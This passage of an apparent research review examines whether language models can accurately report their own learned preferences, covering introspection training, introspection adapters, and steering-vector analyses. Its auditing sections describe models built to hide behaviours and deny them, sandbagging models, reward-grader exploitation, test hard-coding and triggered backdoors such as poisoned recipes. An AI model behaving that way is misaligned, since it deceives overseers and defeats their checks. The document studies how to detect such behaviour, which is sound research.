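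Poor measurement of the choices could therefore make the reports look much less accurate than they are. The experiment's results limit how large this effect can be. The target weights contain no noise, because the experimenters set them. By the formula, the correlation between learned and target weights cannot exceed $\sqrt{\text{rel}_L}$, even if the model learned the rules perfectly. That correlation was .84 for GPT-4o, so $\sqrt{\text{rel}_L}$ must be at least about .84. Correcting for noise in the learned weights can therefore raise GPT-4o's .54 to at most .54/.84, or .64. For GPT-4o-mini, the limit is .50/.87, or .57. If the noise is random and unrelated to the reports, as both limits assume, most of the inaccuracy is in the reports themselves.

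It isn't clear that anyone should correct for noise in the reports. A model that answers +60 for ceiling height in one conversation and −20 in the next has given an unreliable report, and an auditor who asks once will get only one of those answers. Averaging ten answers hides some of this unreliability. If, for example, a single answer had a reliability of .5, the average of ten would have a reliability of .91, and a correlation of .54 based on that average would correspond to about .40 for a single answer. The spread of GPT-4o's ten answers would show how far this applies to it.

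The same noise makes it harder to tell whether a model describes its own choices or the rule in its training data. If its reports match the target weights better than they match its learned weights, that could be because the targets are free of noise. Researchers could instead give the model several hundred choices for each character, find the attributes on which its learned weights clearly differ from the targets, and see which of the two the reports follow. They would also have to rule out guessing, because if the differences come from common-sense preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues suspect, a model could predict them from common sense.

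### Signs without sizes

The correlation reflects both the signs of the weights and their sizes, and it depends far more on the signs than one might expect.

Imagine a model that has learned the sign of every weight and nothing about sizes. It reports +50 for every attribute that counts in favour and −50 for every attribute that counts against. Rescale the weights to run from −1 to 1, and call a weight $w$ and the sign in the report $s$. Both average zero, so their correlation is

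$$r = \frac{E[ws]}{\sqrt{E[w^2]\,E[s^2]}} = \frac{E|w|}{\sqrt{E[w^2]}} = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/3}} \approx .866$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all weights. The average size of a weight is 1/2 and the average square is 1/3, because the weights are uniform. A model that knows no sizes at all can thus score .866, well above anything the models achieved in their reports.

Now let the model get only a share $p$ of the signs right, with mistakes equally likely for large and small weights. Each wrong sign cancels a right one, so

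$$r = .866\,(2p - 1)$$

For $r = .54$, this gives $p = .81$, so GPT-4o could have reached its result by getting only 81% of the signs right, compared with 50% by guessing. For GPT-4o-mini's $r = .50$, the share is 79%.

The table compares this with two other imaginary reports that would also produce the observed correlations.

| What the report contains | Correct signs needed for .54 | Correct signs needed for .50 |
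|---|---|---|
| Exact sizes, with random mistakes in sign | 77% | 75% |
| No sizes, with random mistakes in sign | 81% | 79% |
| No sizes, with correct signs for large weights and guesses for the rest | 69% | 67% |

In the last row, "large" means above about 61 on the 100-point scale for a correlation of .54, and above about 65 for .50. This pattern is more realistic than random mistakes because an attribute with a weight of 3 rarely decides a choice, so the demonstrations contain little evidence about its sign.

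The correlation of .54 alone can't show that the reports are quantitative. In the first two rows, a model with perfect information about sizes reaches .54 with 77% correct signs, and a model with no information about sizes reaches it with 81%.

These figures depend on the learned weights being uniformly distributed. The target weights are uniform by design, but training and regression can change the distribution. If the learned weights followed a bell curve, the maximum for a report of signs alone would be about .80 and GPT-4o would need 84% correct signs, but the conclusion would be the same.

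A report that gets the sign of every weight right but not the sizes can still lead to wrong predictions. If a model reported (50, −50, 50, −50, 50) for Bourne's invented weights, the report would correlate with them at .88. But using it to predict his choice in the example gives 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.3, which favors option B. He takes A, because suction matters most to him. By a rough calculation, a rule based on signs alone would agree with the full rule in about 85% of random pairs.

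The same doubt applies to what the models learned. A model that had learned every sign but treated all attributes as equally important would have weights that correlate with the targets at .866, or somewhat less with noise from the fifty choices. The actual figures were .84 and .87. GPT-4o-mini's result suggests that its choices reflected some differences in the size of the weights, but this is less certain for GPT-4o. Researchers could settle it by looking only at pairs where the full rule and the signs-only rule give different answers, as they do in Bourne's case.

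Even counting only the signs of the weights, the models reported much more information than the risk test requires. Getting 81% of signs right conveys about 0.3 bits per attribute, or roughly 150 bits over 500 attributes, compared with at most one bit for "risk or safety". The sign is also often what an auditor most needs to know. If a model that screens loan applications counts an applicant's age against them, it matters more to know that than to know the exact amount. But a correlation of .54 doesn't show that models can accurately make statements about size, such as "floor area counts 2.3 times as much as natural light".

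### Checks that would show knowledge of size

Correlating the absolute values of the 500 pairs of learned and reported weights would help show whether a model can report the sizes of its weights as well as their signs. This simple calculation needs no other data. A model that could report only the signs would score about zero, even if it got every sign right.

The other method is to compare rank order within each character, again ignoring signs. Bourne's order is suction, hose reach, noise, filtration and dirt capacity. Random guessing would pick the most important of the five attributes one time in five and get the complete order right one time in 120. Clearly higher rates over a hundred characters would be good evidence that the model's reports at least partly reflect the sizes of the learned weights. Rank order also avoids the problem of overall scale, because it never compares Bourne's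 weights with Macbeth's.

Averaging several answers could spoil either check. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the sizes of the weights and gives inconsistent signs for one of them, answering +50 six times and −50 four times. The average is +10, which looks like a small weight. If the model gave the same sign every time, the average would be +50 or −50. The signs of large weights are probably the easiest to learn, so the averages would track the true sizes even though no single answer contained any information about size. To prevent this, researchers should drop the signs before averaging.

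A low score would also need careful interpretation, because noise affects sizes more than signed weights. Uniform weights from −1 to 1 have a variance of 1/3, but their sizes, which run from 0 to 1, have a variance of only 1/12. If the reliability of the signed weights is .8, the same noise reduces the reliability of the sizes to about .5. A fair test of size would therefore use more than fifty choices per character. Plunkett and colleagues have published all hundred choice settings, so other researchers can run longer tests, including on newer models.

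Researchers could also ask about size and direction separately, as Morris and colleagues did with people. Their participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely, and said which of two values they would have preferred. Researchers can then score each kind of knowledge on its own.

### The human benchmark

Plunkett and colleagues compare their models with people, though the comparison is less direct than it looks. The highest correlation they cite between people's reported and actual weights is about .80, from the study by Morris and colleagues (Adam Morris worked on both papers). GPT-4o's correlation of .54 is well below that, although further training on accurate reports narrowed the gap.

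Morris and colleagues ran three studies, each with about 240 American adults after exclusions. People chose between homes to rent in two of the studies and between films in the third. Each person made 100 choices and then reported their weights. The average within-person correlation was .80 in the first study of homes and .86 in the second, but only .57 for films.

These averages are also a different statistic from the one for the language models. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person over nine attributes and then averaged the results, whereas Plunkett and colleagues calculated one correlation over all attributes of all characters. Morris and colleagues also fitted a single regression to everyone's weights, which gave lower values and is closer to the method used for the models, though not identical.

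| Study of people | Average correlation within each person | Single regression | Single regression without people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | .80 | .65 | .44 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | .86 | .74 | .58 |
| Films | .57 | .52 | .43 |

The last column leaves out people who decided by a single attribute. They made up about half of the participants in the studies of homes and 15% in the study of films. They only had to name that attribute to report their weights perfectly. The language models had no such easy cases, since every character had five random weights. The figures for people who used several attributes, .43 to .58, are close to the models' .50 and .54.

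That doesn't make the models as good as people at describing themselves, because some differences between the tasks favour people and others favour the models. People reported their weights straight after making their choices and could think back over what they had picked, whereas the models answered in a fresh context. To measure how much the choices alone reveal, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to other people, who then estimated that person's weights. These observers reached average correlations of about .63 for homes and .32 for films. People's memory of their choices could therefore explain much of their accuracy, but not all of it.

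People also chose according to preferences they already had, and it was often obvious which way those preferences would go. Almost anyone choosing a home would prefer a better kitchen and less traffic, whereas characters like Macbeth and Bourne are as likely to want the worse kitchen or the louder machine as the better or quieter one. On the other hand, the models had fifty demonstrations for each character and no other demands on their attention, while people had to read nine attributes in each of a hundred pairs.

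Other research on people gives lower figures. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* studies how well parents know what influences their choice of school. It reports that weights obtained in different ways, such as from self-reports and from choices, usually correlate at .40 to .70. Both language models' correlations fall within that range. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict people's average correlation in the studies of homes. The mean prediction was .44, and only three predicted a value as high as .80.

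In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The GPT-4o version of ChatGPT was significantly less accurate than people. Three newer models, ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

This suggests that the results for GPT-4o may understate what later models can do. But in *Worth the Weight* nobody had trained the models to follow unusual preferences. A model that likes large, quiet homes, as most people do, can describe its choices fairly well by describing what most people like. Newer models may give better reports because they know more about their own choices, or because their choices have become more conventional and so easier to guess. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train the newer models on random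 weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

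## Training models to report more accurately

When Plunkett and colleagues first asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report their learned weights, the models had not been trained to do so. The reported and learned weights correlated at .54 and .50. The models may have had little information about their learned weights, or they may have had more than their reports showed. In the second case, training them to report weights should make the reports more accurate.

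Plunkett and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models again, this time on examples of correct reports. They call this introspection training, but take no position on whether the models introspect.

### Practice on half of the characters

In Experiment 2, the practice examples covered fifty of the hundred characters. Each example paired the request for five numbers with the right answer. The experimenters then asked for the weights of the other fifty characters. The model had learned to make these characters' choices but had never seen their weights in writing. The experimenters also ran the experiment with the halves swapped, so every character was tested once.

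The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. If the weights were evenly spread, the best estimate of a single weight from GPT-4o's report would typically be wrong by 39 points, down from 49. GPT-4o could have made this gain just by getting more signs right, because a model that reported only the sign of each weight would go from .54 to .74 by getting 93% of the signs right instead of 81%.

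The practice examples can't have supplied the missing information. The experimenters drew all the weights at random, so knowing Macbeth's weights doesn't help predict Bourne's. Any new information in the models' reports on the other fifty characters must have come from the earlier training on those characters' choices.

The practice examples used the target weights as the right answers, although the experimenters scored the reports against the learned weights. The learned weights probably still reflect some common-sense preferences, and practice on them would have taught the models to predict these, for example by raising every answer about floor area because most people like space. Their scores would then have improved through common sense. Practice on the target weights avoids this problem because those weights don't reflect common sense.

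However, the practice can teach a model to misdescribe itself. If the target weight is −70 but the model's choices reflect a weaker weight, the practice example still gives −70 as the right answer. A model that recited every target perfectly would score only .84 for GPT-4o or .87 for GPT-4o-mini, because those are the correlations between the target weights and the learned ones. GPT-4o's score of .74 is therefore only .10 below the best that this practice could teach.

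A mismatch between the explanations a model is trained on and its own behaviour may do less harm than one would expect. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour. Pure imitation would have produced explanations that matched the other models better, so something in the trained models ties their explanations to their own behaviour.

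### Learning to use the answer scale

The models may have learned only how to use the numerical scale. The prompt doesn't define negative numbers, so a model could have learned that Macbeth strongly dislikes high ceilings and still answer +70, because ceiling height strongly affected the decision.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that knows every weight exactly but uses minus signs for only a share $q$ of the characters, and reports bare sizes for the rest. With uniform weights, its correlation is

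$$r = \frac{q}{\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3}{4}(1-q)^2}}$$

This gives .54 when $q$ is 48% and .74 when $q$ is 72%. The whole gain in Experiment 2 could therefore come from a model that knew every weight exactly from the start and learned to use minus signs more often. It is implausible that GPT-4o knew that much, but the example shows that a score can improve without the model knowing more.

Using the scale unevenly has a similar effect. A model with perfect knowledge would score .77 if its answers covered the full scale for half of the characters and a tenth of it for the others. Training on answers that always use the full scale would also correct this.

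A model's reports can also be wrong but still contain information about its preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on choices with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reported weights ended up negatively correlated with their learned weights. A negative correlation carries as much information as a positive one of the same size. A hypothetical model that scored −.4 could score +.4 just by learning to reverse the signs of the weights it reports.

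Researchers could test this explanation by giving another copy of the model practice with the scale alone. Each prompt would describe a character's tastes in words, such as a strong dislike of high ceilings, and the right answer would translate them into numbers. The copy would learn what minus signs mean and the scale's range, but it would not practice reporting what it had learned from choices. If its reports on the hundred original characters improved as much as in Experiment 2, the practice in that experiment had taught only the scale. Plunkett and colleagues report no such comparison.

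### Preferences that nobody trained in

Experiment 3 used a hundred new characters with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. No demonstration had covered any of them, so the models had to rely on what they had already learned about the characters and options. Each model made 100 choices per character, and a regression estimated the weights behind them. The models reported their weights before and after practice, which this time covered all hundred original characters.

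The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall gain runs from .21 to .35, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the practice improved a more general ability, or at least a tendency, to report accurately. They argue that practice in reciting weights instilled by fine-tuning would not have improved the reports for Valjean.

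That is a fair argument against one narrow explanation, but common sense could still explain the results. A model can use the general knowledge that guides its choice for Valjean to infer which attributes probably matter to him, and so could anyone else with that knowledge. The earlier experiments prevented this by using random weights, which were not used here. Consistent with this explanation, the reports on new characters already reached .46 and .40 without practice, whereas untrained models had done little better than chance on random weights. Atkinson and colleagues similarly found that, before any training on choices, all versions of Qwen3 larger than 0.6 billion parameters reported their weights better than chance, and larger versions did so more clearly. The researchers suggest that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

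Common sense and a better grasp of the answer scale could therefore explain all of Experiment 3's results. Testing this requires an observer control, in which an outsider answers the same questions about the model and is scored the same way. GPT-4o-mini would be a convenient observer of GPT-4o because it had the same practice and reported on the same new characters. The only remaining step would be to correlate its reports with the weights behind GPT-4o's choices. A correlation near .71 would mean that an outsider could have guessed most of what GPT-4o reported, while a much lower one would suggest self-knowledge. The most informative attributes would be those on which the two models choose differently, because on the others GPT-4o-mini could be right about GPT-4o by describing itself.

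Plunkett and colleagues report no such control for Experiment 3, although they could calculate it without new data. Until someone does, Experiment 2 is the better evidence, even though Experiment 3 supports the more exciting claim.

### Accurate reports without practice

If the gain in Experiment 2 was more than a better use of the scale, the model might already have been able to use what it had learned about Macbeth to describe his weights, and practice made it do so more reliably. Or practice might have created a decoder, a new process that translates traces left by the training on choices into numbers. Before the practice, those traces would have guided the model's choices but would not have helped it describe them.

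Fine-tuning a model to report on itself may give it a mechanism for that task instead of revealing a general capacity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) avoid models fine-tuned for their task for this reason in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which tests whether models can detect tampering with their activations. The distinction matters to an auditor because a mechanism learned by practising reports of attribute weights may be useless for other kinds of habit, whereas a general ability should carry over.

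The best evidence that practice isn't always needed comes from Atkinson and colleagues. They trained the largest Qwen3 model in their study, with 32 billion parameters, on choices alone and saved it at several points. At checkpoint 1000, its learned weights correlated with the targets at .82, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at only about .25. By checkpoint 3000 the first figure had risen modestly to .92 and the second had jumped to .83. The model had not seen a single correct report. (These figures are averages over characters, so .83 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's .74.)

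GPT-4o may have been partway through the same process when its training on choices stopped. If so, more demonstrations might have helped as much as the practice did. This is a guess, because the result depends on the model. In the main comparison of sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed signs of recovering accurate reports. Among the Gemma 4 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested, strong reports appeared only at 31 billion parameters, and without the long delay.

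The 32-billion model already chose well at checkpoint 1000, so its parameters held information about the weights. The delay may have occurred because that information was not yet in a form the model could use for a report. To test this, researchers could give both checkpoints the practice from Experiment 2 and compare how many examples each needs. If a handful brought the early checkpoint up to .83, the knowledge was probably already in a usable form. If it needed thousands, that would suggest the practice was creating something the model lacked.

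### One adapter for many models

Attribute weights are a narrow subject, and an auditor usually wants an answer in words. Shenoy and colleagues trained for such answers. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and made hundreds of copies, each with a small adapter that gave it one known behaviour. One copy brings up tidal pools in any context, and another introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling. Some follow a simple rule when choosing, such as always buying the cheapest home, which is similar to the Macbeth experiment.

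They then trained one further adapter, the introspection adapter, to work with all of these copies. At each step they attached it to several copies, asked each a general question about unusual characteristics, and adjusted the introspection adapter to make the correct first-person description more probable. The copies themselves stayed frozen. The quantity to minimise was

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

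where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the adapter that gives copy $i$ its behaviour, $A$ is the introspection adapter, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the correct description. The sign $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter.

$A$ has no index because every copy gets the same introspection adapter. Every copy also gets the same kind of question, so only $\Delta_i$ can make the right answers differ. An adapter that had only memorised a list of descriptions would have no way to select the right one. To succeed with a copy that was not used in its training, the adapter has to turn some information in that copy's $\Delta_i$ into a verbal description.

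The adapter could still learn something superficial, such as repeating the rule a copy was following if the copy's training replies kept mentioning it. Shenoy and colleagues rewrote such replies to remove explicit references to the rule. They also added examples in which the wrong trigger leaves the behaviour unchanged and mixed in ordinary chat.

After this first round, the adapter sometimes described behaviours that a copy didn't have. A second round used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The researchers sampled descriptions from copies kept out of the first round, and another language model rated their accuracy from 1 to 10. The better answer in each of these pairs had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least two points lower. In other pairs, the better answer was the true description and the worse one described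 an unrelated behaviour.

### How well the adapter works on unfamiliar models

Shenoy and colleagues made 682 copies in eight categories, though the adapter in most of their main tests used only six of the categories. They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to them. A separate language model questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter as the tool, at least one guess was correct 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best one that inspects a network's internals reached 44%.

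A lead of six points is modest, especially as the 56 models share only 14 behaviours. It is more impressive that 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once with the adapter attached, even though they were trained not to. But one correct answer among many is a lenient standard, and an auditor who doesn't know the truth has to pick it out from the wrong ones.

Another test used a model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, an automatic grader that developers use in training. In answers to 100 general questions, the model reported 2 of these habits without the introspection adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up by generalising from the others. It never stated the goal that connected the habits, which was to score well with the grader. The adapter was trained on copies of a model that each had one behaviour, so it may not have learned to identify a common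 cause.

The error rate is easiest to see in the test on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The test used two sandbagging models from the UK's AI Security Institute that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With an adapter whose training included other sandbagging models, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. If half of the models under suspicion were sandbagging, such a claim would be true about 68% of the time. If only one in ten were, it would be true about 19% of the time. A single claim of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence, though the adapter is useful for deciding which models to examine further. The adapter also failed to describe the specific form that the sandbagging took.

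Introspection adapters worked much better on larger models. Shenoy and colleagues trained them in the same way for three Qwen3 models and tested them on held-out copies. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 77.3% for the largest (14 billion). Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. An earlier version of the method had not worked on unfamiliar behaviours, and the researchers consider the increase in size the main reason for the improvement.

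The flat rates without the adapter don't support the conclusion that larger models have more self-knowledge. Larger models may have more that they don't report, or their internal traces may only be easier to decode, since a capable model needs less help to turn a trace into a fluent sentence.

### What the adapter reads

Every model copy used to train the adapter differs from the same original by one recent round of fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that outside methods can detect, and the adapter could have learned to translate those traces into words. It would then describe what fine-tuning changed rather than how the model behaves, and would not report habits the original model already had.

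Shenoy and colleagues ran a related test, starting with two AuditBench models. One gives Anthropic's researchers uniformly positive feedback while treating other people normally, and the other cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. From each model, they made copies with additional behaviours and trained an introspection adapter to report only the additions. The correct answers in training therefore never mentioned the original behaviour, although every copy had it.

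With the adapters applied, the starting model described the old habit in 8% and 10% of answers. When the same habits were added after the adapter was trained, as in the usual procedure, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, neither model described its habit.

The drop of more than half is consistent with an adapter that mainly detects recent changes. That doesn't easily explain the remaining 8% and 10%, because the adapter still described the old habits even though its training had always rewarded it for describing something else. The habits are so peculiar that it probably didn't guess them, though it would help to know how often it reports them for models that don't have them. The adapter seems to have learned something broader than detecting differences from the original model, but it works much better when there is a difference to detect.

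It may also matter that the adapter sits inside the model it describes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, models trained to explain their own computations generally did better than other models trained to explain those same computations. Self-knowledge could explain this, but a decoder inside the same network also has a more ordinary advantage. The network's later layers are already adapted to the activations its earlier layers produce, while another model would first have to learn to read them. The finding shows that a model is a good place to build a decoder for itself, but not that it had one before training.

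### Describing a behaviour without performing it

A single adapter for all models relies on each new model resembling those it was trained on. In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested how often this assumption fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3 14B in eight ways. Seven gave the model a hidden behaviour, such as answering in French whenever a rare string appears in the prompt or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and one served as a control. The introspection adapter reported some behaviours correctly 100% of the time and others never. Where it failed, more than 95% of its answers described a specific but wrong behaviour.

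The model used may have disadvantaged the introspection adapter, because Shenoy and colleagues got their main results with 70 billion parameters and found that size matters a lot. Even so, an auditor can't tell from a confident answer whether the adapter works in that case.

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new reporting adapter for each model, which requires the model's fine-tuning data but no examples of correct reports. They first look for a direction in the model's activations that represents the learned behaviour. They run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and the same number of neutral prompts, and record the activations just before each reply begins. They then subtract the average for the neutral prompts from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. Steering vectors are computed in a similar way.

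They suggest that this direction usually has little influence when someone asks the model about itself, because the model falls back on stock claims to be helpful and harmless. The reporting adapter is trained to keep the direction active while the model answers. But this alone may make the model perform the behaviour. For example, when asked whether anything about its replies is unusual, it might reply in French instead of saying that it uses French.

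To prevent this, Kutsyk and Zieliński extracted another direction from 168 pairs of replies with the same content, where one reply describes a style in plain English and the other performs it. The pairs cover five languages, six formats and three personas. French isn't among the languages, so the pairs can't reveal the answer. Averaging the differences gives a direction that separates describing from performing, and the training penalises the adapter whenever the activations fall too far towards performing.

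The complete objective adds up three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_S$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_A$ pulls the activations towards the learned behaviour, and $\mathcal{L}_S$ keeps them on the side of describing. $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is ordinary training on replies to 37 general questions about the model, which keeps the model from refusing or drifting out of English. The constants $\lambda_A = 1$ and $\lambda_S = 10$ set the balance between the terms. Removing any of the terms made the reports collapse.

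This method produced some correct reports for all seven hidden behaviours, including those where the introspection adapter produced none. It roughly halved the rate of wrong descriptions, but the rate remained considerable, and the training may contribute to it. Many of the 37 questions come with the beginning of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". A model with nothing unusual about it can't complete that sentence truthfully.

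Does this training reveal knowledge the model already had, or does it create a decoder? Kutsyk and Zieliński do not assume that the model knows about its behaviour, and their method supplies much of what self-knowledge would have to provide. The researchers choose which data to compare and locate the direction, and their adapter then forces it into the answer. When they substituted a random direction with the same geometry, the reports disappeared. So the link between the behaviour and the report is new. The ability to put an active direction into words is probably old, since the training never showed the model a correct description. The introspection adapter, by contrast, was trained on hundreds of correct descriptions and could have learned more of the translation from them.

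Because the method needs the fine-tuning data, an obvious alternative is to have another language model read the data and describe the behaviour. That would probably be enough for the French replies. It would be less reliable where narrow training has made a model broadly harmful, as can happen after training on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that their adapter's reports predicted such broad effects, which are not obvious from the data alone. If a capable reader of the same data fails to predict them, the reports must contain information about the model that the reader could not infer from the data.

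## What training changes inside the model

On several of the tasks described so far, an adapter mostly changes a model's activations in the same way for every prompt, although it could change them differently for each one. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on choices between risk and safety, on hidden functions and on hidden cities. Each adapter pushed the activations along nearly the same line whatever the text was about, so fine-tuning had done little more than install a steering vector.

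### A single direction

Apart from a fixed scaling factor, an adapter adds $BAx$ to a layer's output. For the rank of 64 that Wang and colleagues used, this is

$$BAx = \sum_{j=1}^{64} (a_j \cdot x)\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ is a row of $A$. Each product $a_j \cdot x$ is a number that depends on the input, so the adapter can mix 64 directions in different proportions for different texts. Its addition is constant only if those numbers barely change from one text to the next.

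To see how much the addition varies, the researchers placed an adapter in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and gave the model two passages, a training example and an unrelated account of Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before the battle of Trafalgar. They recorded the vector the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens (pieces of text) of each passage. They then compared all 40 vectors in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the cosines had an absolute value close to 1.

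Training probably puts little pressure on the adapter to vary its effect with the input. In the risk task, every demonstration calls for the same push, and no example penalises that push on unrelated text, such as a passage about Trafalgar. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides supporting evidence from other fine-tuned models. The paper compares activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. The paper warns that such strong traces may not appear after broader training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chatbot.

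The cosine test uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it ignores the length and sign of the vectors the adapter adds. An adapter that added five units of a vector at one token and subtracted two at the next would pass. The test therefore shows that the adapter's changes lie along a single direction, but a further experiment is needed to show whether adding a constant amount of that vector is enough.

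### Replacing the adapter with a vector

Wang and colleagues ran that experiment by extracting a fixed vector from the adapter and using it alone. They found its direction in two ways. One was to take the first principal component of the 20 recorded vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most. The other was to scale each vector to length 1 and average the results. They set the vector's length to how far the adapter's output extended in that direction, averaged over the 20 tokens.

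The researchers also trained vectors from scratch. They froze the whole model and adjusted only the vector, a list of numbers, until the demonstrated answers became probable. This experiment is more informative because the vector learned only from choices, and the researchers then tested it on questions about the rule.

On risk, functions and cities, the trained vectors did as well as the adapters or better. The extracted vectors did somewhat worse, although on the function $3x + 2$ they matched the adapter when added in early layers. Their results there were more erratic, and they carried over less well to questions about the function. The part of the adapter's output that varies with the input therefore seems to contribute to the adapter's effect.

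For functions and cities, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. The vector may carry the information "Tokyo", but they decided which name it belongs to by choosing where to add it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk or Tokyo in a form that its later layers use for many purposes. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the right concept, and the later layers then use that concept as they did before training. This would explain how a model trained only on distances can answer questions about a city's food.

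If so, researchers could guess the vector without any training. For a hidden function that divides by four, they would take the model's activations for "divide_by_four" and subtract those for the meaningless name. This guess works well in early layers. But the trained vectors hardly resemble it, and vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points hardly resemble each other. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, which preceded the paper, found a cosine similarity of only about .5 between an extracted vector and a trained one that both made the model cautious. Many vectors can evidently have the same effect, so the idea that each concept has a single direction is too simple. Researchers also can't always tell what a vector represents from the words closest to it. For Tokyo, these included "teger", "URI" and "engender".

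### How little training is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how small an adapter can be and still produce accurate self-descriptions. They wrote the adapted layer as

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA\right)x$$

where $W$ is the frozen matrix, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that scales the adapter's effect. They set $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 256$, and put the adapter in a single layer.

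Besides the risk test, the researchers used two other tasks. In one, they trained a model to write insecure code and then asked it whether its code is secure. In the other, a word game, the model tries to get a user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They then asked the model about the word indirectly, for example by requesting a dictionary definition of whatever it wants the user to say.

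They extracted steering vectors much as Wang and colleagues had. At each of the last 20 tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and took the first principal component of the differences:

$$\Delta h_i = h_{\text{LoRA},i} - h_{\text{base},i}, \qquad v = \text{PCA}_1\left(\{\Delta h_i\}_{i=1}^{20}\right)$$

The researchers then added a multiple of $v$ to the original model's activations. They trained other vectors directly to make the desired answers in the training data more probable. Each score is the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

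| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

The smallest adapter matches the largest on risk and scores a little higher on code, but it falls behind in the word game. The comparison slightly flatters it, because Bozoukov and colleagues report the best single layer for each task. (Their main table gives the large adapter's rank as 32, while their appendix gives 64.)

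More seriously, neither main table includes results for the model before training. A score of .85 on insecure code would mean little if the model already called its code insecure most of the time beforehand. In one word-game question, the model has to pick the secret word from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed one time in ten. In another, the model has to say how it feels after being told that the user has said "Ring", and nobody can work out the guessing rate for that question in advance.

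A rank-1 adapter's additions at its layer, $(a \cdot x)\,b$, are always multiples of $b$, which makes the success of the extracted vector less surprising. The experiment can only show that a fixed multiple works almost as well as one that varies with $x$. Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence of what training tends to produce, because their adapters could have used 64 directions but ended up using one.

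### A separate direction for each subject

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that a model has a separate direction for self-awareness in each subject rather than one general direction. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on risk and on insecure code, and obtained three directions for each subject: the adapter's column $b$, the principal component and the trained vector. The nine cosines between risk directions and code directions ranged from −.27 to .19.

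These cosines are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because vectors trained for the same function can also have low cosines with each other. The more extreme values are also far from zero for a space of 5,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about .01 in magnitude. A cosine of −.27 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The researchers also removed the part of each risk vector that lay along a code direction. The trimmed vectors still scored .92 to 1.00 on the risk questions, and code vectors trimmed the same way scored .82 to .87 on the code questions. But removing a component with a cosine of $c$ leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of a vector's length, which is 96% even for the most extreme pair. The trimmed vectors were almost the same as the originals, so they could hardly have performed much worse.

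Swapping the vectors between topics is a better test. Risk vectors scored only .18 to .22 on the questions about code, and code vectors scored .10 to .11 on the questions about risk. So a vector that makes the model call itself risk-seeking does not make it call its code insecure. This supports separate directions, though it is what we should expect from a vector for risk. The simplest reading is that these vectors represent risk and insecure code, and none represents self-awareness.

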